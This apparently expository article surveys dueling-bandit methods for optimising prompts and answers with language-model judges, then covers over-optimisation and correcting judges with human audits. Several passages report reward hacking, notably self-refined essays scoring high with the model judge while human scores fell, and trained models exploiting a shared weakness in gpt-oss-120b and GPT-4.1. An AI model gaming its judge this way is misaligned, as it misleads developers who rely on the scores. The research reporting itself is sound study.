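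On at least six of the 13 tasks, PDO led by less than 1.5 percentage points, a margin smaller than the variation the researchers report for its results. PDO also used 750 verdicts, while SPO used 60 (20 rounds of three). The main results therefore don't show that PDO makes better use of a judge than SPO does. The researchers later matched the two methods' budgets on the geometry task, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as PDO's judge, and PDO found better prompts than SPO at each budget they tried.

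Rewriting the leading prompts gave statistically significant gains on eight of the 16 tasks, and no significant losses, compared with runs that kept the original 20 prompts. Accuracy rose from 91.9 to 97.9 per cent on Web of Lies and from 61.1 to 67.2 per cent on geometry. However, the runs with rewriting tried 40 prompts instead of 20, so some of the gain may have come from having more candidates.

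### Six learners on web questions

The researchers also tested PDO on MS MARCO, a set of questions that people typed into Bing, with human-written answers. They used four types of question, asking for descriptions, entities, numbers and locations. Llama 3.3 scored the final answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the human ones. PDO's leading prompt overtook the typical SPO prompt within a few rounds.

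Llama 3.3 also judged the duels, so its scores could favour prompts that suited its own biases. Models from other families also gave PDO's prompts higher scores. Ten students compared outputs from PDO and SPO on 20 questions without knowing which was which. Their preferences matched Llama's scores 87 per cent of the time on average, but the researchers had picked only questions on which Llama gave the two outputs different scores.

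They then gave six learners the same judge and the same number of verdicts, starting from 50 prompts. The averages below cover the four types of question.

| Learner | Score after 5 rounds | Score after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.31 | 4.41 |
| Self-Sparring | 4.30 | 4.41 |
| RMED | 4.27 | 4.37 |
| MergeRUCB | 4.24 | 4.34 |
| RUCB | 4.24 | 4.34 |
| Random pairs | 4.21 | 4.31 |

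Double Thompson Sampling did about as well after 5 rounds as random pairs did after 15, so it needed roughly a third as many judge calls. Self-Sparring, which also samples from a posterior, did just as well. RUCB and MergeRUCB choose duels by their confidence bounds, and both ended slightly behind random pairs on the entity questions.

The researchers suggest that when verdicts are limited, such learners use too many of them to separate nearly equal prompts. This seems plausible, since 750 verdicts (50 in each of 15 rounds) can't cover all 1,225 pairs once. But the best and worst learners finished only a tenth of a point apart on a five-point scale, so the choice of learner mattered less than the ranking might suggest.

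In a further test on the same 50 prompts, the judge either compared outputs in duels or gave each output a score from 1 to 5, without seeing the correct answer. Across two judge models and four types of question, duels led to a better prompt than scores did in seven of eight cases. This is more direct evidence for comparisons than Sood's analysis, which derived its comparisons from scores.

### How well the judge recognised correct answers

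In the oracle test described earlier, the learner searched 20 fixed prompts. With Llama 3.3 as judge, the learner's leading prompt reached about rank 2 on Tracking-7 and 2.5 on Web of Lies, but stayed around ranks 6 to 8 on geometry.

With the oracle as judge, the learner needed four rounds. The published pseudocode compares one pair per round, but finding the best of 20 prompts takes at least 19 comparisons, even with an infallible judge. The learner must therefore have compared several pairs in each round.

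This oracle never chooses the less accurate prompt, but even a judge that recognised every correct answer sometimes would, on inputs where only that prompt gave the right answer. Part of the oracle's advantage over Llama 3.3 would therefore remain even if Llama made no mistakes.

The researchers also measured how often the judge chose the correct answer when two prompts gave different answers. If the errors are symmetric, the earlier formula 1/(1 − 2e)² converts these rates into the number of duels needed relative to an error-free judge.

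| Task | Llama 3.3, correct | Duels needed | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, correct | Duels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 59% | × 31 | 87% | × 1.8 |
| Web of Lies | 85% | × 2.0 | 99% | × 1.04 |
| Tracking-7 | 89% | × 1.6 | 98% | × 1.1 |

The factors match the results. Llama's errors on the last two tasks had about the same effect on a learner as halving its budget, and the search still came close to the best prompt. On geometry, 750 of its verdicts carry about as much information as 24 error-free verdicts.

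### Random or systematic error on the geometry task

Random error alone could explain why the search stalled on geometry. Twenty-four good verdicts are too few to put 20 prompts in order, although they can do better than chance, which would give an average rank of 10.5. If random error is the cause, a much longer run would eventually find the best prompt. The flat curve is consistent with this explanation, because with errors this frequent, any improvement could be too slow to notice.

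Systematic error could produce the same curve, and PDO's second type of verdict is a possible source of it. The 59 per cent figure covers only inputs on which the prompts gave different answers. When the answers were the same, the judge compared the reasoning, and it may consistently favour the style of explanation that one prompt produces.

Suppose two prompts give different answers on 40 of 100 inputs, and the better prompt is right on 25 of these and the worse one on 15. With Llama as the judge, at 59 per cent accuracy, the better prompt wins these duels by only about 21 to 19. If the judge then prefers the worse prompt's reasoning on 32 of the other 60 inputs, the worse prompt wins overall by about 51 to 49. With Claude as the judge, at 87 per cent accuracy, the better prompt wins the first 40 duels by about 24 to 16 and still wins overall despite the same preference. A small systematic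 preference can therefore decide the result when the judge often makes random errors.

The published figures can't show which kind of error caused the stall. Llama's 59 per cent is an average over pairs of prompts. It could be right 59 per cent of the time on every pair, or 80 per cent on some pairs and 35 per cent on others. The verdicts would favour the wrong prompt only in the second case, on the pairs where it was right 35 per cent of the time. The improvement with Claude doesn't identify the cause either, because a stronger judge would probably make fewer errors of both kinds. Either a much longer run with Llama or a table of its verdicts for each pair would help identify it.

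The answer affects which judge a developer should pay for. If the errors are random, Llama needs about 17 times as many geometry duels as Claude, so it is cheaper overall only if each duel costs less than a seventeenth as much. If the errors are systematic, no number of Llama verdicts is enough. On Tracking-7 and Web of Lies, Llama needs only 1.5 to 2 times as many duels, so the cheaper judge is probably good enough. The researchers recommend using a strong model as judge during the search and then running the chosen prompt on a cheaper model.

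### Giving less weight to unreliable verdicts

In a separate test, the researchers paired a more accurate prompt with a less accurate one for each task. On most tasks, the judge reliably preferred the more accurate prompt when only that prompt led to the right answer. When both answers were right and the judge had to compare the reasoning, it still tended to prefer the more accurate prompt, but less clearly. The judge was inconsistent on Geometric and Salient, two of the tasks where PDO lost.

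They therefore tried discounting verdicts based on reasoning. Normally the winner of a duel gets one win and the loser none. With the discount, the winner gets 0.5 + γ and the loser 0.5 − γ, so the verdict counts in full at γ = 0.5 and as a tie at γ = 0. At γ = 0.2, the winner gets 0.7 and the loser 0.3, which reduces any lead from such verdicts to 40 per cent of its size.

In the example, the worse prompt leads by 32 to 28 on reasoning. The discount reduces this lead from 4 to 1.6, so the better prompt's lead of about 1.8 on answers is just enough for it to win. If the judge preferred the worse prompt's reasoning by 33 to 27, the discounted lead would be 2.4 and the worse prompt would win again. The discount can therefore offset a slight bias but not a strong one.

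In tests on six tasks, γ = 0.2 generally led to a good prompt sooner and to a better final rank than counting every verdict in full. However, each discounted verdict still adds one full comparison to the record, so the Beta distribution narrows as quickly as it would without the discount. After many such verdicts, the distribution is narrow and implies that two prompts are nearly equal, when it should perhaps still be wide. Adding less than one comparison for an unreliable verdict would avoid this.

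### One model that writes and judges the answers

*Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best answer to a single question, whereas PDO searches for one prompt to use on a whole task. One language model writes the candidate answers, judges duels between them and writes new answers based on the winners. The search doesn't use known correct answers or a separately trained scoring model.

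Duel-Evolve fits a Bradley-Terry score to each answer in its pool and estimates how uncertain that score is. The pool can hold up to 200 answers, which make 19,900 pairs, so keeping a separate estimate for each pair, as PDO does, would leave almost all pairs without evidence. With Bradley-Terry scores, a new answer that beats one strong answer can rank above many others it has never been compared with.

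In each generation, the program first refits all the scores to the full record of duels. It then draws a random score for each answer from the current probability distribution for that answer's score, and sends the answers with the highest draws to the judge in pairs. Finally, it shows the model several leading answers and a few recent ones whose quality is still uncertain, along with their scores, and asks for improved versions. The program stops comparing an answer once the high end of its estimated score range falls below the low end of the leader's.

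The judge sees every pair in both orders, and the program discards the comparison unless the same answer wins both times. This removes a constant position bias β, but with β = 2.4 and a score difference of 0.5, the program would discard 83 per cent of comparisons. It would need about 400 queries to separate the two answers, roughly as many as if it had counted each contradiction as half a win for each answer.

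The filter also exaggerates the differences between answers. The earlier formula for independent verdicts implies that the better answer wins in both orders e^(2d) times as often as the worse one, where d is the difference in their scores. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the remaining verdicts therefore estimates 2d instead of d. The ranking stays the same, but the program may stop comparing weak answers sooner than the judge's preferences justify.

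### Results on mathematics and programming

Karlekar and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, on 150 multiple-choice MathBench problems ranging from middle-school to college level. The share of problems solved rose from 57 to 90 per cent in the first ten generations and reached 94 per cent by generation 64. The strongest alternative scored at least 20 percentage points lower. GEPA, one of the alternatives, had used correct answers to improve its prompt.

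The second test used 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and a larger Gemma model. A solution counted only if it passed every hidden test. Duel-Evolve solved 37.4 per cent, over 12 percentage points more than either GEPA or Feedback Descent, a method that revises one answer at a time. The judge also received the results of running each program on one to four public examples, so its verdicts rested partly on evidence from outside the model.

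The comparisons give each method the same number of generations but not the same amount of computation. On MathBench, each generation of Duel-Evolve adds 12 answers, while each round of Feedback Descent adds one. Over 150 generations, Duel-Evolve writes about 1,800 answers to every question and also judges them. For a programming problem, the limit is about 8,000 programs, minus duplicates. The early results are more encouraging for a developer with a limited budget, since ten generations on MathBench take about 120 new answers per question.

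Best-of-N comes closest to testing the method's parts separately. It uses the same duels and Bradley-Terry scores to choose among independently written answers, but without generating improved versions. On MathBench it did about as well as a majority vote, so nearly all of Duel-Evolve's gain came from rewriting. On LiveCodeBench, Best-of-N beat both GEPA and Feedback Descent, which suggests that the judge's choices were useful there even without rewriting. Karlekar and colleagues had set the model to write more varied programs, which may have given the judge better candidates.

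This leaves open how much the judge contributed to the rewriting. A run that rewrote randomly chosen answers would help measure this, because the model might improve almost any set of drafts given enough attempts. Karlekar and colleagues don't report such a run or how often the judge chose the correct answer. Without the judge's error rate, a developer can't estimate how many duels the method would need on a harder task.

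In principle, Duel-Evolve is more exposed to systematic error than PDO, because it compares fixed texts instead of drawing fresh inputs. Self-preference is less of a concern, since the same model wrote all the candidates. But a model that makes an algebraic mistake may fail to notice it when judging.

The MathBench result shows that such mistakes seldom decided the outcome there. On the nine problems that Duel-Evolve got wrong, the judge may have preferred a wrong answer, or the model may never have written the right one. Karlekar and colleagues expect more trouble in open-ended work such as summaries and dialogue, and warn that the method amplifies a judge's systematic biases, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones. For mathematics, they asked the judge for the "most convincing" reasoning and answer, which could encourage that preference.

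### Training a model on another model's preferences

A training loop uses the winner of each duel to change the model that writes the answers, so the arms change throughout the run. Liu and colleagues treat this kind of training as a contextual dueling bandit and built such a system, called SEA. They trained language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using at most 50,000 preference queries.

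For each post, the model in training writes 20 summaries. SEA's beliefs about their quality come from 20 small neural networks that share a language model as their base and learn from the verdicts so far. Choosing one of these networks at random serves as the random draw in Thompson sampling. The first arm is the summary that this network scores highest. The choice of the second depends on the purpose of the loop:

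- If users will read both summaries, SEA chooses the favourite of another randomly drawn network.
- If paid annotators supply the labels, it chooses the summary whose result against the first one the networks disagree about most.

SEA then trains the model on the verdict. After the first 1,000 samples, it replaces about 30 per cent of the outside verdicts with verdicts from its own networks, which it can query without calling the outside judge.

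Liu and colleagues simulated the annotators. In most experiments, the preferences came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model, which is a network that scores each answer. The summary with the higher score always won. Such a judge has no position bias, gives the same result every time for the same pair and can't produce cyclic preferences, so it is much easier to learn from than a model that reads two answers and picks the better one.

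The main measure was the win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred the trained model's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries. SEA reached a given win rate with between a fifth and a half of the queries needed by a passive method that draws two summaries at random. It also did better than two earlier methods that choose their comparisons. These results come from three runs per experiment.

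The researchers also compared ways of choosing the second summary. Picking another likely favourite gave the best summaries during training, but picking the summary whose result was most uncertain produced a better final model for the same number of queries. Choosing both summaries purely for uncertainty gave worse summaries during training than the first method and a worse final model than the second. This supports the distinction between minimising regret and identifying the best arm, even when the learner is training a language model.

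In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as judge. SEA was still the best method, but the order of the others changed, and the results varied more, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were partly random. One method that had worked well with the reward model learned quickly at first but then fell behind the passive method, while another that had struggled finished ahead of the passive method. A developer should therefore test a learner with the kind of judge it will have in use, because a perfectly consistent judge can give a misleading comparison.

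SEA's main experiments measure success by the judge's preference matrix, so the win rates show how efficiently SEA learns its judge's preferences. If the reward model and human readers disagreed about what makes a good summary, SEA could reach a high win rate sooner without producing summaries that people prefer. PDO's results on reasoning tasks and Duel-Evolve's results on mathematics were instead scored against correct answers.

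### Choosing a model for each request

*LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies a contextual dueling bandit to routing, where the arms are language models and the learner picks suitable ones for each request. One test took its preferences from MixInstruct, a dataset in which ChatGPT had compared the answers of eleven open models on every request. The most successful model ranked first on only 21 per cent of requests, so always choosing the same model would usually miss the best one.

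Chiang and colleagues converted ChatGPT's verdicts into scores, with one point for a win, half a point for a tie, and a bonus for a model that beat all the others. The learner received feedback simulated from these scores with a Bradley-Terry model, rather than the verdicts themselves. They also used the scores to measure regret. This conversion removed any cycles in ChatGPT's preferences and any effect of the order in which it had read the answers.

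The learner needs a description of each model's strengths. Chiang and colleagues built one by averaging numerical representations of the requests that the model had answered best. These descriptions gave lower regret than ones from a general-purpose OpenAI text model. Chiang and colleagues also removed the requests that an OpenAI model rated as most ambiguous. Removing 8 per cent worked better than removing 15 per cent, probably because some of the additional requests were still informative about the models.

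## What happens when candidates are optimised for the judge

PDO and Duel-Evolve generate new candidates from the winners of earlier duels. A learner that only chooses among existing arms can lose no more than the gap between the best and worst arms in the pool, however bad its judge is. That limit disappears once the learner generates new arms from winners, because the search can produce answers that the judge overrates more than anything in the original pool. Over-optimisation occurs when candidates do better with the judge while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

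### The best of twenty, according to the judge

A judge overrates the answers it ranks highest, even in a fixed pool. Suppose there are 20 answers whose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score for each answer is its quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5. The errors are fixed, so repeated duels don't average them out. This judge is fairly good, since it puts 85 per cent of randomly chosen pairs in the right order.

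The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12. The highest of 20 normal draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the judge's favourite has a score of about 2.09. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. When the averages are zero, it reduces to

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

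The winner's quality here is 2.09 × 1/1.25, or 1.67, so the judge overrates it by 0.42. The judge's errors average zero over the pool, but an answer is more likely to win if the error is in its favour. A perfect judge would have picked an answer of quality 1.87, so the errors reduce the quality users get by 0.20.

The table shows results for larger pools. In the last column, the judge also overrates one answer in a thousand by so much that that answer beats every ordinary one.

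| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.45 | 1.35 |

When the judge's errors are normally distributed, a larger pool always helps. The overstatement grows from 0.42 with 20 candidates to 0.86 with 10,000, but quality grows four times as fast. When the judge also makes rare large errors, quality peaks at about 150 candidates and then falls, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a badly overrated answer. The chance is 2 per cent with 20 candidates and 63 per cent with 1,000. Quality recovers slightly at 10,000, where the judge can choose among about ten such answers. A human check on 100 random answers would miss errors this rare nine times in ten.

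Real judges can be much worse than the one in this example at picking from a small pool. The example judge's scores have a correlation of 0.89 with quality, and it captures 89 per cent of the gain that a perfect judge would achieve over a random choice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares GPT-5's scores with reference scores for four answers to each of 5,000 requests. The overall correlation was 0.47, but much of it came from requests on which all the answers were good or all were bad. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was 0.27, and GPT-5's choices captured only 21 per cent of the possible gain.

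Ties were part of the problem, since GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare the two answers directly, the share of the possible gain captured rose from 21 to 61 per cent on the same pairs. However, 500 of the 7,000 pairs were easy, which raised the figure, and direct comparison didn't always help as much when there were four answers to choose from. Still, for small fixed pools, a judge that misses good answers seems a bigger concern than one that overrates its top choice.

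### Writing new candidates to win duels

Suppose the loop creates its 200 candidates in ten generations of 20, each consisting of variations on the previous winner. If the variations inherit the winner's quality and the judge's error about it, and vary from there as much as the original answers did, each generation adds 1.67 to quality and 0.42 to the error. After ten generations the judge overrates the winner by 4.2, compared with about 0.6 if it had chosen from a single pool of 200.

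This may still be worthwhile while quality is rising. But quality usually levels off, because an answer that is already correct and clear can't become much more so. The variations then differ less in quality, and more of what the judge selects is error. If the standard deviation of the error stays at 0.5 while that of quality falls from 1 to 0.5, the share of each gain in score that comes from better quality drops from 80 to 50 per cent. The share is 20 per cent when the standard deviation of quality is 0.25, and 4 per cent when it is 0.1. The judge's scores keep rising throughout, so this decline can't be detected from them.

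Quality stalls in this calculation, but it would fall if the features the judge overrates also made answers worse. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. Longer answers may always be better in the judge's training data, so it learns to prefer them, but beyond some point extra length stops helping. Optimising for the judge's preference moves answers towards lengths beyond that point. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the same problem in training, where the model gradually produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

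### When the measured quality turned down

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the decline. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and used the large model's score, the gold score, as the measure of true quality.

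The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, as it would from a fixed pool. In reinforcement learning, the language model is updated step by step to earn higher proxy scores. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Selecting from a large enough pool can therefore cause the gold score to fall even if no answers are rewritten, as in the last column of the table.

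The researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. In best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is about log n − 1, so d grows very slowly with n. If the gain peaked at 100 candidates, it would take about 5 million to lose it all. The second curve falls back to zero at e, or about 2.7, times the distance of its peak. In reinforcement learning, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run could lose its whole gain in less than three times the steps it took to reach the peak. Changing the model that writes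 the answers therefore needs closer supervision than drawing more answers from the same model.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons delayed or reduced the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a search should go for a given number of comparisons. They prove that the gain in quality can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

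Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. If σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 10,000, the limit is 3.3, and choosing the best of about 550 answers already reaches the largest KL divergence that can help. A million comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.5.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied 600 to 300,000 comparisons to smaller proxies, which then chose among up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gold score grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, and the pattern largely held when about a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula.

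A developer can't use the formula to decide when to stop a loop with an off-the-shelf language model as judge, because nobody knows how many relevant comparisons such a model has learned from. Both studies also use a reward model in place of people, so their results don't account for any difference between that model's preferences and human ones.

### Essays that got worse while their scores stayed high

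In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times each. A second instance of the same model scored every version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Three human raters, from a team of 23 with a background in the humanities, also scored each version by the same criteria without knowing its history.

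The model and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After the revisions, the model's scores were much higher than the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the model's stayed level. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. In depth, detail and style, the essays stopped improving after one revision or got worse in the last few revisions.

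The shared conversation seems to have mattered more than the judge's general preferences. When a fresh instance of GPT-3.5 scored each essay alone, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores was also statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge were given different numbers of earlier versions. A judge in a loop should therefore be given only the texts it has to compare, as PDO's judge is, and not their history. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. The models are old and the set of essays is small, so the fifth revision shouldn't be used as a general stopping point.

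### Training against language-model judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-standard design with language models as judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then trained three other language models for up to 1,200 steps to earn high scores from these judges. Some of the judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately.

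When the judge scored without reasoning first, its scores kept rising during training while those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, much as in the earlier studies. This happened even with a 14-billion-parameter judge. When the judge reasoned first, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, even with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The two kinds of judge had differed only slightly in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set, so a developer choosing between them by agreement rate would have had little warning of the difference.

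The rise in the gold score was also misleading. The researchers read the answers and found that the trained models had learned to exploit a weakness in gpt-oss-120b instead of answering well. GPT-4.1 had the same weakness, although it had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred one trained model, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B, to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. That result ranked the trained model above several frontier models. The researchers had added a rule to the judges' instructions after seeing such answers in early runs, but it didn't prevent the problem.

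This is the strongest evidence against relying on a second model to confirm a result, since GPT-4.1 agreed with gpt-oss-120b and both were wrong. Both are OpenAI models, however, so a judge from another developer might not have shared this weakness. The result also comes from long training runs, which apply far more optimisation pressure than a search over a few dozen prompts. People can also design answers to mislead a judge, so a developer who accepts candidates from strangers needs more protection than one who generates them internally.

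### Gains that survived a change of judge

In PDO's tests on web questions, Llama 3.3 both judged the duels and scored the results. To check its scores, the researchers took ten prompts from PDO and ten from SPO and had four other models score the same stored answers on a five-point scale.

| Judge | PDO | SPO | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
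| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

PDO kept its lead under every judge. Its average margin under the four new judges was 0.15, about five-sixths of the original lead. In the example of the 20 answers, the winner would keep four-fifths of its score under an independent judge. The comparison is rough because the models may use the scale differently, but it fits a mild selection effect better than serious over-optimisation.

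The new judges also saw the reference answers, which makes it harder for style alone to earn a high score. But they may share preferences with Llama 3.3, and the test covered only questions that asked for a description. SPO's prompts had also been optimised for a judge's approval. If both methods had moved towards features that judges favour but people don't, the margin between them could still be large. The original prompts' scores would have been a better baseline.

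*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* also provides human evidence: ten students agreed with Llama's scores 87 per cent of the time on average. They all answered the same 20 questions, so the sample is effectively closer to 20 than to 200. Even if agreement varied between questions as much as possible, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, so the agreement is clearly better than chance. But the result covers only questions where Llama's scores differed. It doesn't show how often people would see a difference when the scores were the same, or whether they would prefer PDO's prompts overall.

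Duel-Evolve provides a different kind of evidence because its mathematics problems have known answers. Karlekar and colleagues report no decline in accuracy over all 150 generations, although one model wrote and judged every answer. This is likely because an answer to a multiple-choice problem is either right or wrong, and a wrong one often contains a step that the model can recognise as a mistake. An essay has no such step to check, so this result is probably weak evidence about open-ended writing.

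The evidence suggests that a short search over prompts is fairly safe with a reasonable judge, especially if the task has checkable answers. The risk grows with the number of generations and is greatest when the loop trains the model that writes the answers.

### A held-out judge or a panel

A held-out judge evaluates only the final result of the search. In the example of the 20 answers, a second judge with independent errors would on average give the winner a score of 1.67, which is its true quality. If the two judges shared half of their error variance, the second would give it 1.88, and comparing the two scores would reveal only half of the first judge's overstatement. In the training runs with gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the judges evidently shared a large part of their error variance.

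A held-out judge is no longer held out once its verdicts are used to select results or revise the loop. If a developer runs the loop ten times and keeps the result that the held-out judge ranks highest, that judge has become part of the search. A developer who revises the loop after every evaluation by the held-out judge will gradually fit the loop to that judge's errors.

A panel uses several judges during the search and averages their scores. With four judges whose errors are independent, the share of the winner's score that is real rises from 80 to 94 per cent. If the judges share half of their error variance, four of them raise it to only 86 per cent, and adding more can't raise it above 89. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and others in which ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it, as expected from this calculation. Judges from different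 developers may share fewer errors than gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 did.

Other designs try to vary what the judges do. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes separate roles, including a model that gathers facts without scoring, one that argues for the candidate, and a challenger that must respect fixed caps on the score. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training models that use tools, draws the judge's instructions at random for each call so that the model in training can't adapt to one fixed wording. It also caps the score at 0.2 if an answer shares no words with the documents the model retrieved.

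Random wording averages out errors that depend on the wording but doesn't remove preferences that persist across wordings. A search can't get around a fixed rule by finding answers the judge prefers, but the rule covers only the failures that someone thought of in advance. When an answer can be checked by running code or comparing it with a source, that check is probably worth more than adding another judge.

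### Stopping early and asking people again

Of the remedies, stopping training early takes the least computation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner. It didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from the original model, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. The team that trained models against gpt-oss-120b also found no benefit from such a penalty and left it out.

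The judge's score does not show when human preference has peaked, so it is hard to know when to stop optimising. People can help by comparing the current leader with the leader from an earlier generation. If they prefer one of the two with probability 0.6, about 185 verdicts are enough to detect the preference. If they no longer prefer the newer leader while the judge still does, more generations are unlikely to help.

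Fresh human labels can also improve the judge during the run. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing a training run into k equal parts and training a new reward model on new labels before each part. At distance d, this adds βd log k to the gold score. A single run gains βd at its peak, so at the same distance two parts would gain about 1.7 times as much and four parts about 2.4 times as much. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every part and that the distances add up, and the researchers expect it to fail if the parts become too short. The ordinary selection effect also remains, since every new reward model has its own errors.

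Human ratings can show whether a judge is reliable enough to track changes during training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), language models supplied both the training reward and the evaluation scores. The three authors rated 150 responses for harmfulness without knowing which model or training step had produced them. On average, the evaluation judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the mean of two raters, while the third rater's had a correlation of 0.82. The judge seemed to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than people did, so the authors use its scores to track changes in harmfulness during training, not to measure absolute levels.

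That sample deliberately covered a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among the close rivals at the end of a search. The choice of answers to check also affects how much error people find. In the example of the 20 answers, people checking a random answer would find an average error of zero, but those checking the winner would find that the judge had overrated it by 0.42. A developer with few human verdicts should therefore use a good part of them on the current leaders.

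## Correcting the judge with a limited number of human labels

Human verdicts on the current leaders show how far the judge overrates them. A developer can also use such verdicts to correct the judge's estimates while still using the judge for most duels. Researchers call a human verdict collected for this purpose an audit. Audits are few and rarely a random sample, so the corrected estimates depend on how the developer combines audits with the judge's verdicts.

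### Why the judge alone fails, and a plain average of audits too

In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a company that has to choose between versions of a customer-service system, such as different prompts and models. A language-model judge scores each output between 0 and 1. A human expert can score the same output but costs more, 20 cents rather than one cent in their example. The best version, or arm, is the one with the highest average human score.

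They prove that the judge's scores alone can't guarantee the right choice, as in the earlier example of two companies with the same judge. Two arms can get the same mix of scores from the judge when one has a human average of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and either arm could be the better one. A method that uses only the judge's scores can't distinguish these two cases, so in at least one of them it picks the wrong arm at least half the time.

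The second part of the theorem shows that averaging the audited cases can pick the wrong arm. In the proof, the developer audits every output that the judge scores above 0.5 and a small share of the others. People agree exactly with the judge about the first arm, and its true average is 0.5. They give the second arm full marks wherever the judge scored it low, and its true average is 0.625. If the small share is 10 per cent, the audited averages approach 0.70 for the first arm and 0.32 for the second, so the first arm wins even though the second is better. Further audits only make this wrong result look more certain.

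Auditing only the doubtful cases can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer is comparing prompts A and B, and swapping the order of their outputs changes the judge's verdict on 40 per cent of inputs. People prefer A's output on 45 per cent of those inputs and 70 per cent of the rest, or 60 per cent overall. A developer who asks people only about the inputs where the verdict changed will wrongly conclude that B is better.

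Although the theorem is about scores, both parts apply to a single pair of arms if a win for A counts as 1 and a win for B as 0, so that A's win rate replaces the average score. The main difference is that a human preference between two outputs applies only to that pair, while a human score for one of A's outputs helps compare A with every other arm, as Ao and colleagues point out. With 20 arms, there are 20 average scores to correct but 190 win rates. A learner could draw each arm's opponents at random and correct only the 20 average win rates, but the arm with the highest average isn't always the Condorcet winner.

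### Adding the average gap between people and the judge

The correction starts from the judge's average and adds an estimate of how far people differ from it:

corrected win rate = average judge verdict + average of (a/π)(human verdict − judge verdict)

Both averages run over all duels. π is the chance that the developer would audit the duel, and a is 1 if the developer did and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π is called inverse-probability weighting. An audited duel that had a 10 per cent chance of being audited counts ten times, because it stands for ten similar duels of which people saw only one.

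In the running example, users prefer A to B with probability 0.60, while the judge prefers A with probability 0.45. Suppose the judge agrees with people in 39 of every 60 duels where they would pick A, and in 34 of every 40 where they would pick B. The developer runs 1,000 duels and audits more often when the judge picks B. The table shows the expected counts.

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B |
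|---|---|---|
| Duels | 450 | 550 |
| Chance of an audit | 10% | 40% |
| Audits | 45 | 220 |
| Audits in which people prefer A | 39 | 84 |
| Audits in which people overrule the judge | 6 | 84 |
| Weight of each audit | 10 | 2.5 |
| Change in A's wins | −60 | +210 |

The judge picked A in 450 of 1,000 duels. The correction subtracts 60 wins and adds 210, giving A 600 wins, or a win rate of 0.60. A plain average of the audits would give A 123 wins out of 265, or 0.46, so the company would choose B. Adding the unweighted gap from the audits to the judge's average would give 0.74, which is too high.

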